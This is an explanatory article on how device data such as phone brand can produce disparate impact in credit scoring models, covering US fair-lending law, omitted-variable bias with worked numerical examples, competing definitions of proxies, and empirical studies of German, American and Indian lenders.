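# Disparate impact from device ownership and other neutral inputs in credit models

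## Credit models, protected groups and two kinds of discrimination

Most large lenders use statistical models to predict whether an applicant will repay, and they base approvals and interest rates on the prediction. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, so their models usually leave those traits out. Approval rates can still differ between groups because the remaining inputs, such as the type of phone or computer a person applies on, may differ between groups too.

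Two people with the same income and credit history might apply online for the same loan, one on an iPhone and the other on an Android phone, and receive different scores from the lender's model. Nobody asked either of them about race, sex or age. Whether the lender has done anything wrong depends on other facts, including who tends to own which phone and how well the type of phone predicts repayment.

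### From application to decision

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), has its own definition of a credit scoring system. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022) it is a system that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction". A lender builds one from past applicants, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not, and looks for the inputs that separate the two. A common method is logistic regression, which produces a formula like this:

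log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted chance of default, the x's are the inputs (income, late payments, perhaps the phone) and the b's are weights that the lender estimates from past data. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of default. Lenders and credit bureaus (companies that collect records of people's borrowing) often turn the prediction into a credit score, where a higher number means a safer borrower.

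The lender then needs a cutoff. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) describes a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay. The shop combined a credit bureau's score with each customer's digital footprint, and screened out anyone whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%. A digital footprint is the data a person leaves by visiting or registering on a website, such as their device type and email provider. The bureau's score ran from 0 to 100, but nearly all customers scored between 90 and 100. A score of 95 corresponded to a default rate of about 2%, and a score of 90 to about 5%.

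Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 10%, and its formula adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for an Android phone, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. If an iPhone user's predicted chance of default is 8%, an otherwise identical Android user's is 11.5%, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second. If the iPhone user's chance were 2%, the Android user's would be 3%, and both would get the loan. The phone therefore affects approval only near the cutoff. But if the lender also sets interest rates by predicted risk, Android users pay more than otherwise identical iPhone users at every level of risk.

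Lenders use AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a model ranks people by risk. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. A model that does this in 70 out of 100 such pairs has an AUC of about 70%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

Berg and colleagues adopt a rule of thumb from earlier research that an AUC of 60% is desirable where a lender has little information, and 70% or more is the goal where it has plenty. The German bureau's score alone reached 68.3%. American scores did worse, at 62.5% and 59.8%, in the two sets of US online loans that they cite for comparison, but the German bureau may draw on gender, age and past addresses, which they note US bureaus may not use under ECOA. A high AUC is not evidence of equal outcomes, because it measures ranking across all applicants together,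 and two models with the same AUC can approve quite different people.

### Whom the law protects, and for which loans

The two federal statutes that matter most are ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. ECOA's central provision, the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, bars discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction". It first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the remaining grounds in 1976. The lending provision of the older Fair Housing Act, the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), dates from 1968. Congress added sex in 1974 and disability and familial status in 1988. A group defined by one of these traits is a protected class.

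| | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No |
| Age (if the applicant can legally sign a contract) | Yes | No |
| Income from public assistance | Yes | No |
| Good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law | Yes | No |
| Familial status (children under 18 at home, pregnancy) | No | Yes |
| Disability ("handicap" in the statute) | No | Yes |
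| Loans covered | All credit, to consumers and businesses | Loans to buy, build, improve, repair or maintain a home, and loans with a home as collateral |

A mortgage falls under both statutes, so the lender has to respect both lists. So does a lender who offers an unsecured loan for a new roof, because the loan's purpose alone brings it under the Fair Housing Act. Credit cards, car loans and ordinary personal loans come under ECOA alone. An arrangement like the German shop's would probably count as credit too if an American shop offered it, since Regulation B's definition includes the right to buy goods and defer payment. State laws can protect further traits, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

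Neither list includes phone brand or income, except income from public assistance, so a lender may prefer richer applicants. A model therefore does not break these laws merely by favouring iPhone owners, or even by using iPhones as a proxy for wealth. Legal problems arise if the people it scores lower belong disproportionately to a protected class.

The U.S. Code lets a lender use age as an input if its scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", but the system may not count the age of an elderly applicant, defined in Regulation B as 62 or older, against them. To qualify as sound, a system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it from time to time. No other trait in the ECOA column gets this treatment, so a lender cannot justify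 using race in a model by showing that it predicts default.

### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait, either openly or through a proxy (an input correlated with the trait) that the lender chose for that purpose. The standard illustrations come from the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that five federal regulators of banks and credit unions (the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA) wrote for their examiners. In one example of open disparate treatment, a lender's stated policy is to offer a credit card with a limit of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 to applicants over 30.

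In most cases, the evidence is less direct. An examiner may find that a lender treated two similar applicants differently, and ask why. If the lender's explanation is not credible, the agency may conclude that the lender discriminated. No one has to prove, beyond the difference in treatment, that the lender was prejudiced or consciously wanted to discriminate.

Disparate impact starts from a neutral practice that the lender applies to everyone alike. The manual's example is a bank that makes no home loans under $60,000. The bank may have adopted this policy only because small loans cost nearly as much to process as large ones, but the policy disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. Disparate impact does not depend on the lender's intent. However, the gap alone is not a violation, and the lender can answer it with a business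 justification, provided that no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

Older versions of Regulation B called this the "effects test", and the official commentary warned lenders that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under it. That warning has since been removed. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, concluded that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the five regulators behind the manual, had already announced that it would look only for disparate treatment, according to ICBA's *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025). Civil rights groups are contesting the CFPB's reading in court, and Rouzer (2026) describes one such suit, filed on 29 October 2026, in *Trump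 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The distinction between the two kinds of discrimination therefore matters more to lenders now, because a gap that a device variable produces without anyone intending it counts only as disparate impact.

### What deleting the trait achieves

Suppose a lender removes race from its data before it builds the model. Two applicants who match on every remaining input now get the same score, whatever their race, and the formula cannot contain a racial equivalent of the $750 card limit. Deletion does prevent that. (It does nothing about the people around the model. If a loan officer can override the score, disparate treatment can come back in through the override.)

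Disparate impact concerns whole groups rather than matched pairs. The earlier formula adds 0.4 for an Android phone. If Android phones are more common in one group than in another, a larger share of that group gets the extra 0.4, and more of its members near the cutoff end up on the wrong side of it. This happens even though the lender treats all Android users alike. Deleting the race column doesn't remove the gap, because the gap comes from the phone column.

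Removing race from the data also doesn't rule out hidden disparate treatment. A lender who wanted to exclude a group could choose an input because it tracks that group, then defend the model by pointing out that the data doesn't include race. This remains unlawful even under the 2026 rule, because the CFPB still bans neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. The same weight of 0.4 might therefore be legal in one lender's model and illegal in another's, depending on why the lender used it.

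With modern credit models, looking for the lender's reason for using a variable often reveals little. An analyst feeds in dozens of variables, the software estimates their weights from past defaults, and the applicant's phone stays in the model because it improved the predictions. There may be no memo or plan behind the choice. This makes a device variable hard to challenge as disparate treatment, so most of the argument over it has to be about disparate impact. A lender that has deleted race from its data may not know that approval rates differ by race, because it can't compare them without some record or estimate of race.

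### Four forms of device data

"Device data" can mean at least four things, and they need not point the same way for a given applicant:

- Whether the person owns a smartphone at all. A lender that takes applications only through an app has made this an entry condition, and people without a smartphone never reach the model.
- The operating system, which is usually iOS or Android on a phone and Windows or macOS on a computer.
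- The model and age of the phone. A new flagship and a six-year-old budget handset can both be Android phones.
- Whether the person applies by phone, by tablet or by computer.

The German study covers two of the four. Berg and colleagues recorded the operating system and the type of device (desktop, tablet or mobile) as separate variables, but not the phone's model or age. Their data also could not show the effect of owning no smartphone, because it included only people who had placed an order online. The two variables were hard to separate, since most desktop computers run Windows and most tablets run iOS or Android, so the main regressions used combinations such as "Android phone" and "Windows desktop". The weight on "Android phone" therefore reflects both using Android and shopping on a phone.

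They also kept a marker for customers whose browser settings blocked tracking, so the model used missing device data as an input.

A person may also own one device and apply on another. Someone with a new iPhone who applies from an old Windows laptop appears in the data as a Windows desktop user, and the lender may never learn about the iPhone. This limits what ownership surveys can show about a credit model. Two groups with nearly equal smartphone ownership may own different phones. Even a survey that records who owns an iPhone does not show who applies on one.

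## How a neutral input carries group differences into a credit score

Borrowers with one kind of device may default more often than borrowers with another for at least three reasons, and each affects protected classes differently.

The type of phone an applicant owns may reflect their income or savings. People with more money buy more expensive phones, and they can also keep up their loan payments after a bad month. If one racial group is richer on average than another, a larger share of its members own expensive phones and a larger share get approved. In this case, phone type also predicts repayment within each group, because richer members of either group are more likely both to own an expensive phone and to repay.

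The type of phone may instead indicate group membership. Suppose one group defaults more often for reasons the lender's data doesn't cover, and its members also tend to prefer Android. Owning an Android phone then predicts default across the whole population, even though it doesn't help the lender compare two members of the same group.

A phone may also predict repayment better in one group than in another. If most people in one group pay for their own phones, while many in the other get theirs from an employer or a relative, a new iPhone is weaker evidence of wealth in the second group.

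It is often hard to tell whether an applicant's phone reflects their finances or their group membership, because the unexplained reasons for a group's higher default rate may be financial. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) tries to split racial disparities in credit decisions into a part where race acts as a direct signal and a part that runs through applicants' finances. But neighbourhood disinvestment, wage discrimination by employers and inherited wealth affect both the finances and the credit outcome, and the data doesn't include them. Observational data alone can't determine the size of each part, because different splits fit the data equally well.

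### What happens when the model leaves out the group

Some algebra shows how a group difference ends up in the weight on a phone. It is exact for a linear model, which is a simpler relative of the logistic regression described earlier:

default = a + bX + cG + error

Here "default" is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if they repay. X is 1 if the borrower owns the phone and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The constant a is the default rate of group A members without the phone. The weight b is the difference in default rates between owners and non-owners in the same group, and c is the difference in default rates between groups B and A among people with the same phone status. The error term covers everything else about a borrower and is assumed to be uncorrelated with X and G.

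If the lender leaves out G and fits the model with X alone, the coefficient on X becomes:

b + c · Cov(X,G) / Var(X)

The covariance, Cov(X,G), is positive if members of B own the phone more often than members of A, and negative if less often. Because ownership is a yes-or-no variable, its variance, Var(X), is the share of people who own the phone times the share who don't. Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the two groups own the phone at the same rate, or if people with the same phone status default at the same rate in both groups.

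Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people. In group A, 4% of people default and 70% own an expensive phone. In group B, 8% default and 40% own one. Within each group, people with and without an expensive phone default at the same rate.

| | Owners | Defaults among owners | Non-owners | Defaults among non-owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 28 (4%) | 300 | 12 (4%) |
| Group B | 400 | 32 (8%) | 600 | 48 (8%) |
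| Everyone | 1,100 | 60 (5.45%) | 900 | 60 (6.67%) |

A lender who sees only the bottom row finds that owners default less often, by 1.21 percentage points before rounding. The formula gives the same answer. The phone has no effect within groups, so b = 0, and c = 0.04. Half of the 2,000 people belong to B, 55% own the phone, and 20% do both, so the covariance is 0.20 − 0.55 × 0.50 = −0.075. The variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Putting these in:

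0 + 0.04 × (−0.075 / 0.2475) = −0.0121

With a cutoff of 6%, the lender approves every owner and refuses every non-owner, so it approves 70% of A and 40% of B. Its records appear to support this policy, since the people it approved default less often than the people it refused. But it has refused 300 members of A who default at 4% and lent to 400 members of B who default at 8%. Within each group, choosing borrowers at random would have produced the same default rate.

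The phone is a very poor predictor of default, with an AUC of about 53%. The model predicts an average default rate of 5.8% for A and 6.2% for B, which is only about a tenth of the true four-point gap. The approval gap is 30 points because the cutoff falls between the model's only two predictions. With a cutoff of 7% the lender would approve everyone, and with a cutoff of 5% it would approve no one.

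Leaving out G did help group B in this example, cutting the approval gap from 100 percentage points to 30. A lender who used group membership would have approved everyone in A and no one in B at the same cutoff, which is open disparate treatment.

Phone ownership can produce a similar gap when it tracks income, but it then also improves the lender's choices. Suppose that in both groups, people with high incomes default at 3% and everyone else at 9%. High earners make up 70% of A and 40% of B, and 80% of high earners own the phone, compared with 30% of the rest. Owners now default at 4.4% overall and non-owners at 7.4%, so the 6% cutoff approves only owners, who make up 65% of A and 50% of B. Unlike in the earlier example, ownership also predicts default within each group. In A, owners default at 3.8% and non-owners at 6.6%, and in B the rates are 5.2% and 8.0%. If the lender adds income to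 the model, the phone's weight falls to zero, because ownership predicts default only through its link to income. In the earlier example, only adding G would have this effect, and the lender may not use G.

### When the same input is less reliable for one group

An input can disadvantage a group even when approval rates are equal. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, half the borrowers are safe and default at 2%, and half are risky and default at 10%. Half of each group owns a particular phone. In group A, 90% of safe borrowers and 10% of risky ones own it, while in group B, 60% of safe borrowers and 40% of risky ones do.

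Owners as a whole default at 4% and non-owners at 8%, so a lender with a 6% cutoff again approves the owners. It approves exactly half of A and half of B, but it refuses 40% of the safe borrowers in B and only 10% of those in A. Anyone who compares only approval rates will miss this. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) similarly notes that two credit scoring models can have comparable approval gaps while their worst prediction errors fall on different groups.

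There is good evidence that ordinary credit scores have this problem. *How Costly is Noise* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) compared American mortgage applicants' scores on VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, with whether they later defaulted. The scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the paper used their other debts, such as car loans.

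Blattner and Nelson find that the fit is worse for some groups mainly because their credit reports often contain too little information ("thin files"), rather than because the scoring formula suits them badly. A more advanced model fitted to the same files can't supply the missing information. New kinds of data, such as device data, might supply it if they are informative about people with thin files.

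Lenders can make the problem worse by how they handle uncertain predictions. Some systems abstain from an automatic decision when a prediction is too uncertain and send the application to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that groups with noisier or less complete credit histories would then face more abstentions and more burdensome reviews, even if the uncertainty threshold is the same for everyone.

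### How weak inputs add up

A person's phone is weak evidence of their race or sex, but a credit model may have dozens of inputs, and weak evidence accumulates. If yes-or-no features each apply to 60% of group B and 40% of group A, a guess at a person's group based on one feature will be right 60% of the time. A majority vote among five such features will be right 68% of the time, among 25 features 85%, and among 101 features 98%.

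This assumes that the features are independent within each group, which real ones usually aren't. An iPhone and an Apple email address partly convey the same information, so a hundred such inputs may tell a lender only as much as a handful of independent ones. Still, deleting any single input achieves little if the rest contain the same information. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this the problem of "redundant encodings". In lending, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* lists income, collateral, neighbourhood and the features of the loan as inputs that may carry information about race.

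A credit model, however, predicts default rather than group membership. A combination of inputs that reveals the group gets weight only if group membership helps to predict default after the other inputs are accounted for. A lender's data can therefore reveal race almost perfectly while the lender's model makes little use of that information.

The type of model also matters. Logistic regression gives each input one weight, which doesn't change with the values of the other inputs. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, are each half iPhone owners and half Android owners. In A, the iPhone owners apply by day and the Android owners by night, while in B the reverse is true. Neither input alone predicts an applicant's group. If 4% of A and 8% of B default, logistic regression will give both inputs a weight of zero and predict a 6% default rate for everyone.

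A decision tree sorts borrowers by one input after another. It can divide them by phone and then by time of day, which produces four subsets, each containing borrowers from only one group. Its predictions are 4% and 8%, the same as if it had a column for group membership. An analyst could get the same result from logistic regression, but would have to think of adding an input for "iPhone at night".

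### Who gains from better prediction

Flexible models can also shift predictions between groups without inferring who belongs to which. *Predictably Unequal*, a set of slides by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2023) on their mortgage research, illustrates this with a case where risk follows an upward-bending curve. A straight line fitted to that curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. When a lender replaces the line with the curve, borrowers with extreme values look riskier and those in the middle look safer. If one group has more members at the extremes, its predicted risk rises on average, even though the new model is more accurate.

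The published version, *Predictably Unequal* (2022), calls this kind of effect "flexibility" and the inference of an excluded trait "triangulation". To find out which matters more, Fuster and colleagues predicted default in administrative data on US mortgages, using logistic regression and machine learning. Mortgages suit the question because lenders have to record applicants' race, so researchers can see which racial groups gain from a model that doesn't use it.

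Fuster and colleagues found that a machine-learning model predicted a lower risk than logistic regression did for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The machine-learning model therefore didn't make most Black and Hispanic borrowers look riskier, but a smaller share of them benefited from it.

Adding race as an input to both models can separate the effect of triangulation (inferring race from other inputs) from the effect of flexibility. Once race is an input, inferring it adds no information, so any change that remains when machine learning replaces logistic regression must come from flexibility. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the unequal effect to flexibility. The split depends on whether race is added before or after changing the model, but they report that the qualitative result is the same either way.

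In a column for VoxEU, an economics site, the same researchers describe how the predictions would affect actual loans, using a simulated market in which lenders rely on one technology or the other to set rates and decide whom to approve. Among borrowers who get a mortgage, the unequal effects on interest rates are strong, but machine learning benefits disadvantaged groups in approvals. A likely reason is that a more accurate model lets a lender find the safe borrowers in a group it would otherwise mostly reject.

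This is decent evidence that inferring race played a minor role in mortgage models, but weaker evidence about device data, because the balance between flexibility and triangulation depends on the inputs. A model that uses many phone, browser and email provider variables may have more information from which to triangulate race than one built on mortgage records.

### A test on a fintech lender's loans

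The best recent evidence from outside the mortgage market comes from an American online platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 loans the platform made in 2019. They had every input to the platform's risk model, which outside researchers rarely get, but not the model's scores. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, and their gender from first names.

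The researchers built two models of their own with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One used only the platform's inputs, and the other also used the estimates of race and gender. Adding the estimates barely changed overall accuracy, raising the AUC from 66.5% to 66.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Errors for particular groups don't show up in the average. The blind model clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's, while it was about right for men and for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. Returns fit this pattern. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans should earn similar returns in every group, but the platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Coots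 and colleagues checked whether the platform had deliberately accepted lower returns from some groups or whether some groups were better at shopping around, but neither explained the gaps.

The two-group phone example has the same pattern as the results for Black borrowers. There, too, the model without G puts B's risk too low (6.2% instead of 8%), because the phone carries over only part of the difference between the groups. If the platform's inputs had fully reconstructed race, adding race would have changed nothing, and the blind model's estimates for Black borrowers would have been right on average. So a modern, flexible model with a lender's full set of inputs still didn't recover everything that race could add. (The estimates of race partly come from addresses, so the second model may also have gained some information about neighbourhoods.)

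The platform may still have approved Black and White applicants at different rates. A group can have a lower approval rate and still get better prices than its default rate would justify, as group B does in the phone example. Coots and colleagues estimate that a model that included race and gender would lower the approval rate of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raise that of women by 1.5, and raise the average interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.8. Using such a model would be illegal disparate treatment. It would also widen the racial approval gap if Black applicants already had the lower rate, so correcting the errors and closing the gap can require opposite changes.

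### Which inputs count as proxies

In the legal literature, "proxy" has a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense comes largely from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article about data mining in employment. In testimony the year before to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst described proxies as criteria that predict what the employer cares about and are also highly correlated with membership in a protected class.

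Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It stopped using distance because neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance could also be highly correlated with race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrying, or how relevant a variable has to be before an employer may use it anyway.

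Some researchers call models with proxies "too good" because their accurate predictions reveal an unequal distribution of the qualities that the employer wants. Other models are "not good enough" because their training data is prejudiced, leaves people out or lacks detail about some groups. A credit model that relies on an unreliable signal from phone data belongs in the second category. More or better data may help there, but it won't remove an inequality that a model has measured correctly.

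Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, think this lumps together two different things. They call an input a proxy only if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from its correlation with the protected trait. They cite Barocas and Selbst among the writers who blur the distinction.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical life insurer whose software charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Many members have a family history of these cancers, and membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that included their genes. The software is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic information. Membership probably isn't a proxy for race, even if Black customers end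 up paying more, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

In terms of the omitted-variable formula, Barocas and Selbst worry about any useful input with a large Cov(X,G), while Prince and Schwarcz look at the whole second term, c · Cov(X,G) / Var(X), which is the part of the coefficient that would disappear if the model included G. In the example where the phone has no effect within groups, that term is the entire coefficient, so the phone is a proxy on either account.

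The case where phone ownership tracks income is harder. Ownership is then correlated with group membership, so it could concern Barocas and Selbst. But owners and non-owners differ by 3.0 points overall and still by 2.8 or 2.9 points within each group, so nearly all of the input's usefulness is unrelated to group membership. A strict reading of "at least in part" would still cover the small remainder, but that reading seems too strict to be useful, since most inputs in a real model would probably fail.

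Prince and Schwarcz call a trait "directly predictive" if it contains information about the outcome that the permitted data can't capture more directly, as genes do for some cancers. When the law forbids using such a trait, they argue, it is "virtually inevitable" that AI will find proxies for it, and banning the obvious proxies only leads to less obvious ones. If a trait only stands in for something measurable, more data can reduce the problem, because the model can use that instead.

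Race seems to have been directly predictive in this sense on the fintech platform, since it still added predictive power beyond all the platform's inputs. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends, though they stress that this is only one possible explanation. Proxies may well have carried part of the effect of race into the blind model, but they didn't carry all of it, so the prediction holds for that lender at most in a weaker form than "virtually inevitable" suggests.

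Applying the narrow test requires data on the protected trait. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race or sex, so they have to estimate them, as the platform did. Prince and Schwarcz propose that the law allow or even require firms to collect such data. They also suggest requiring statistical models that keep only the predictive power of the permitted variables.

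## What a borrower's device predicts about repayment

The phone examples so far have used invented default rates, but real ones are available from the German furniture shop described earlier. Berg and colleagues analysed 270,399 invoice purchases made there between October 2015 and December 2016, with an average order of about €320. If a customer didn't pay on time, the shop sent three reminders and then passed the claim to a debt collection agency, on average three and a half months after the order. Berg and colleagues count this transfer as a default.

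The bureau had a score for the customer in 94% of purchases. The other 15,580 purchases came from unscorable customers, whose credit histories were too thin for a score. The shop didn't charge riskier customers more, so higher prices can't have caused the differences below.

| Device used for the order | Default rate, scorable customers | Default rate, unscorable customers |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 0.94% | 2.49% |
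| Desktop computer | 0.74% | 2.16% |
| Tablet | 0.91% | 1.64% |
| Mobile phone | 2.14% | 6.21% |
| Any iOS device | 1.07% | 2.35% |
| Any Android device | 1.79% | 4.80% |
| iPhone | 1.80% | 4.66% |
| Android phone | 2.53% | 7.73% |

Among scorable customers, Android users defaulted about 1.7 times as often as iOS users, but this ratio exaggerates the difference between phones. About 72% of the iOS orders came from iPads, while only about half of the Android orders came from tablets, and tablet users on both systems rarely defaulted. Android phone users defaulted about 1.4 times as often as iPhone users, and the ratio for tablets was the same.

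Whether customers shopped on a phone made a bigger difference to default rates than the phone's brand. Among scorable customers, iPhone users defaulted more than twice as often as desktop users, so a model built on this data would rate an iPhone user as riskier than someone on a Windows computer. Differences in who applies by phone may therefore affect approval rates as much as differences in who owns an iPhone.

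Default rates for scorable customers are all low, and more than 97% of those with Android phones paid before the shop called in debt collectors. The rates for unscorable phone users are much higher but less certain, because they are based on only 61 defaults among Android users and 32 among iPhone users.

### How much the device adds to a score

Raw default rates mix the effect of the phone with the effects of everything else that differs between users of different phones. Berg and colleagues therefore ran a logistic regression of default on the whole digital footprint. Compared with a Windows desktop, an Android phone added 1.05 to the log-odds of default and an iPhone added 0.72, a gap of 0.33. The gap grew to 0.38 when they added the credit bureau score, and to 0.40 when they also added age, gender, region, month, order size and type of furniture. The invented weight in the earlier example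 is also 0.40, by coincidence.

The last step is a partial version of Prince and Schwarcz's narrow test for a proxy. The phone's weight didn't shrink, as it should have if the phone had mainly stood in for age or gender. The data doesn't include race or ethnicity, so nobody can run the same check for those traits.

The footprint as a whole ranked customers about as well as the bureau's score did. Berg and colleagues also tested whether the models worked on new data. They first fitted the models to a random half of the orders and tested them on the other half. They then fitted them to orders up to February 2016 and tested them on orders from August 2016 onwards.

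| Model | AUC on the same orders | AUC on the other half | AUC on later orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau score | 68.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Digital footprint | 69.6% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| Both | 73.6% | 72.8% | 73.9% |

The footprint's lead over the bureau's score almost disappears in the last column, so it is safer to call the two equally good. Using both is clearly better than using either alone in every test. The two sources contain mostly different information, with a correlation of only about 10%.

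The device accounts for a modest part of the digital footprint's predictive power. Device type and operating system alone reach an AUC of 59.0%. Removing them from the footprint would lower its AUC by 1.7 percentage points, to about 67.9%. By the same measure, the customer's email provider contributes 2.4 points and a typing error in the email address contributes 1.8, even though only about 1% of customers made one.

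These contributions are relative to the other footprint variables, without the bureau's score. A lender that already knows an applicant's credit history and income might gain less from the device, or conceivably more. (Whether any such gain would be a legal defence for using the variable is a separate question.)

For unscorable customers, the footprint had an AUC of 72.2%, or 68.4% on orders that the model hadn't seen. It worked about as well for these customers, who have thin credit files, as for everyone else. These results are for the whole footprint, not the device alone.

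### Does the device stand for income?

Berg and colleagues suspect that devices predict default partly because they reflect income, since US research has found that owning an iPhone or iPad is one of the best predictors of a high income. They had no data on customers' incomes, so they divided the footprint variables by whether they cost money to change. A new device or a paid email account costs money, so they classed those variables as possible stand-ins for income. The other group included the time of day, the choice among free email providers, typing errors, and whether the customer had arrived through an advert.

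The variables that may reflect income had an AUC of 61.0%, compared with 67.4% for the other variables. Removing the possible income variables from the full footprint lowered the AUC by 2.2 points, while removing the others lowered it by 8.5. So the footprint probably contains a good deal of information besides income.

We learn less about the device itself from this comparison. The second group did better mostly because it contained more variables, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed that the device belonged in the income group, so the comparison can't test whether the device predicts default because of income. Owning an iPhone may partly reflect character, for instance if people who care about status are more likely to buy one. And a variable that costs nothing to change may still be related to income. For example, someone who orders furniture at 2 a.m. may work night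 shifts.

An Indian study had the salary data that the German one lacked. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) examined about 273,000 loans that a lender approved through its mobile app between 2016 and 2018. Most borrowers were young salaried workers. The loans ranged from 10,000 to 200,000 rupees (about $140 to $2,800) and lasted at most 180 days. About 12% ended in default.

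iPhone owners had about half the odds of default of other borrowers (an odds ratio of 0.496) in a model that also included borrowers' apps, calls, texts and contacts. Adding salary, age, education and job to the model moved the ratio slightly further from 1, to 0.459. If iPhone owners had lower odds of default because they earned more, adding salary should have brought the ratio closer to 1.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the income explanation. But salary was an odd predictor in this sample. Other things being equal, higher earners defaulted more often, perhaps because they took out larger loans. The model also didn't include savings or family wealth, which an iPhone might still indicate.

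The halving of the odds also appears only after statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the difference is small. iPhone owners took out 11.2% of the loans that defaulted and 12.0% of the loans that didn't, which works out to a default rate of about 11.2% for iPhone owners and 12.0% for everyone else.

It is not clear why the adjustment makes such a large difference. Part of the reason may be that the regression covers only borrowers with complete data. Apple's ban on ordinary apps reading call logs or text messages may also contribute. If the ban made the lender's records show iPhone owners making few calls and sending few texts, the model would have overestimated their risk, and the iPhone variable would have partly corrected the error.

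The iPhone variable hardly improved the ranking of borrowers, raising the AUC from 60.5% to 60.8%. Only 12% of borrowers owned an iPhone, so it could do little to distinguish the rest from one another. *Fintech and Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft, adds that the lender's early loans were the main source of defaults and that the default rate on loans from 2018 was only 3%. The estimates may therefore describe the lender's first customers better than its later ones.

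### Who gained and who lost credit

The German shop began using the digital footprint on 19 October 2015. For most orders of up to €1,100, it started using the bureau's score on the same day, so nobody can separate the two effects. But it was already using the score for larger orders and for customers whom a second, more basic credit bureau didn't recognise, so only the footprint was new in those cases.

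Berg and colleagues compared this second set of orders in the six weeks before and after the change, leaving out repeat customers. The default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, a drop of about 36% (the paper reports 42%, which doesn't match its own figures). The share of customers offered an invoice rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%.

| Customer's bureau score | Offered an invoice, before | Offered an invoice, after | Default rate, before | Default rate, after |
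|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest third | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.84% | 0.88% |
| Middle third | 85.2% | 87.7% | 1.82% | 2.14% |
| Lowest third | 31.6% | 27.5% | 6.33% | 3.75% |
| Unscorable | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.65% | 6.44% |

The shop approved about as many people as before, but different ones. According to Berg and colleagues, customers with low bureau scores and good footprints gained credit, while those with medium scores and poor footprints lost it. Overall, however, approvals rose in the middle third of bureau scores and fell in the lowest third.

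Customers without the invoice option could still pay in advance, but only 45% of them completed the purchase, compared with 85% of those who had the option. Some of that difference may reflect the kinds of customers in each group.

Unscorable customers as a group got no more credit than before. Berg and colleagues argue that these customers still benefited, because the shop said it couldn't have sustained a default rate of 11.65% and would probably have stopped lending to them. The shop had previously chosen among them with an "address score", based on the creditworthiness of people in their area. Berg and colleagues consider the footprint less discriminatory because it doesn't depend only on where someone lives. That is plausible, but they can't tell from their data whether the people who lost credit belonged disproportionately to one ethnic group.

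The shop made the change for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. Still, a seasonal explanation seems unlikely, because default rates didn't fall at the same time of year in 2016, when the shop changed nothing.

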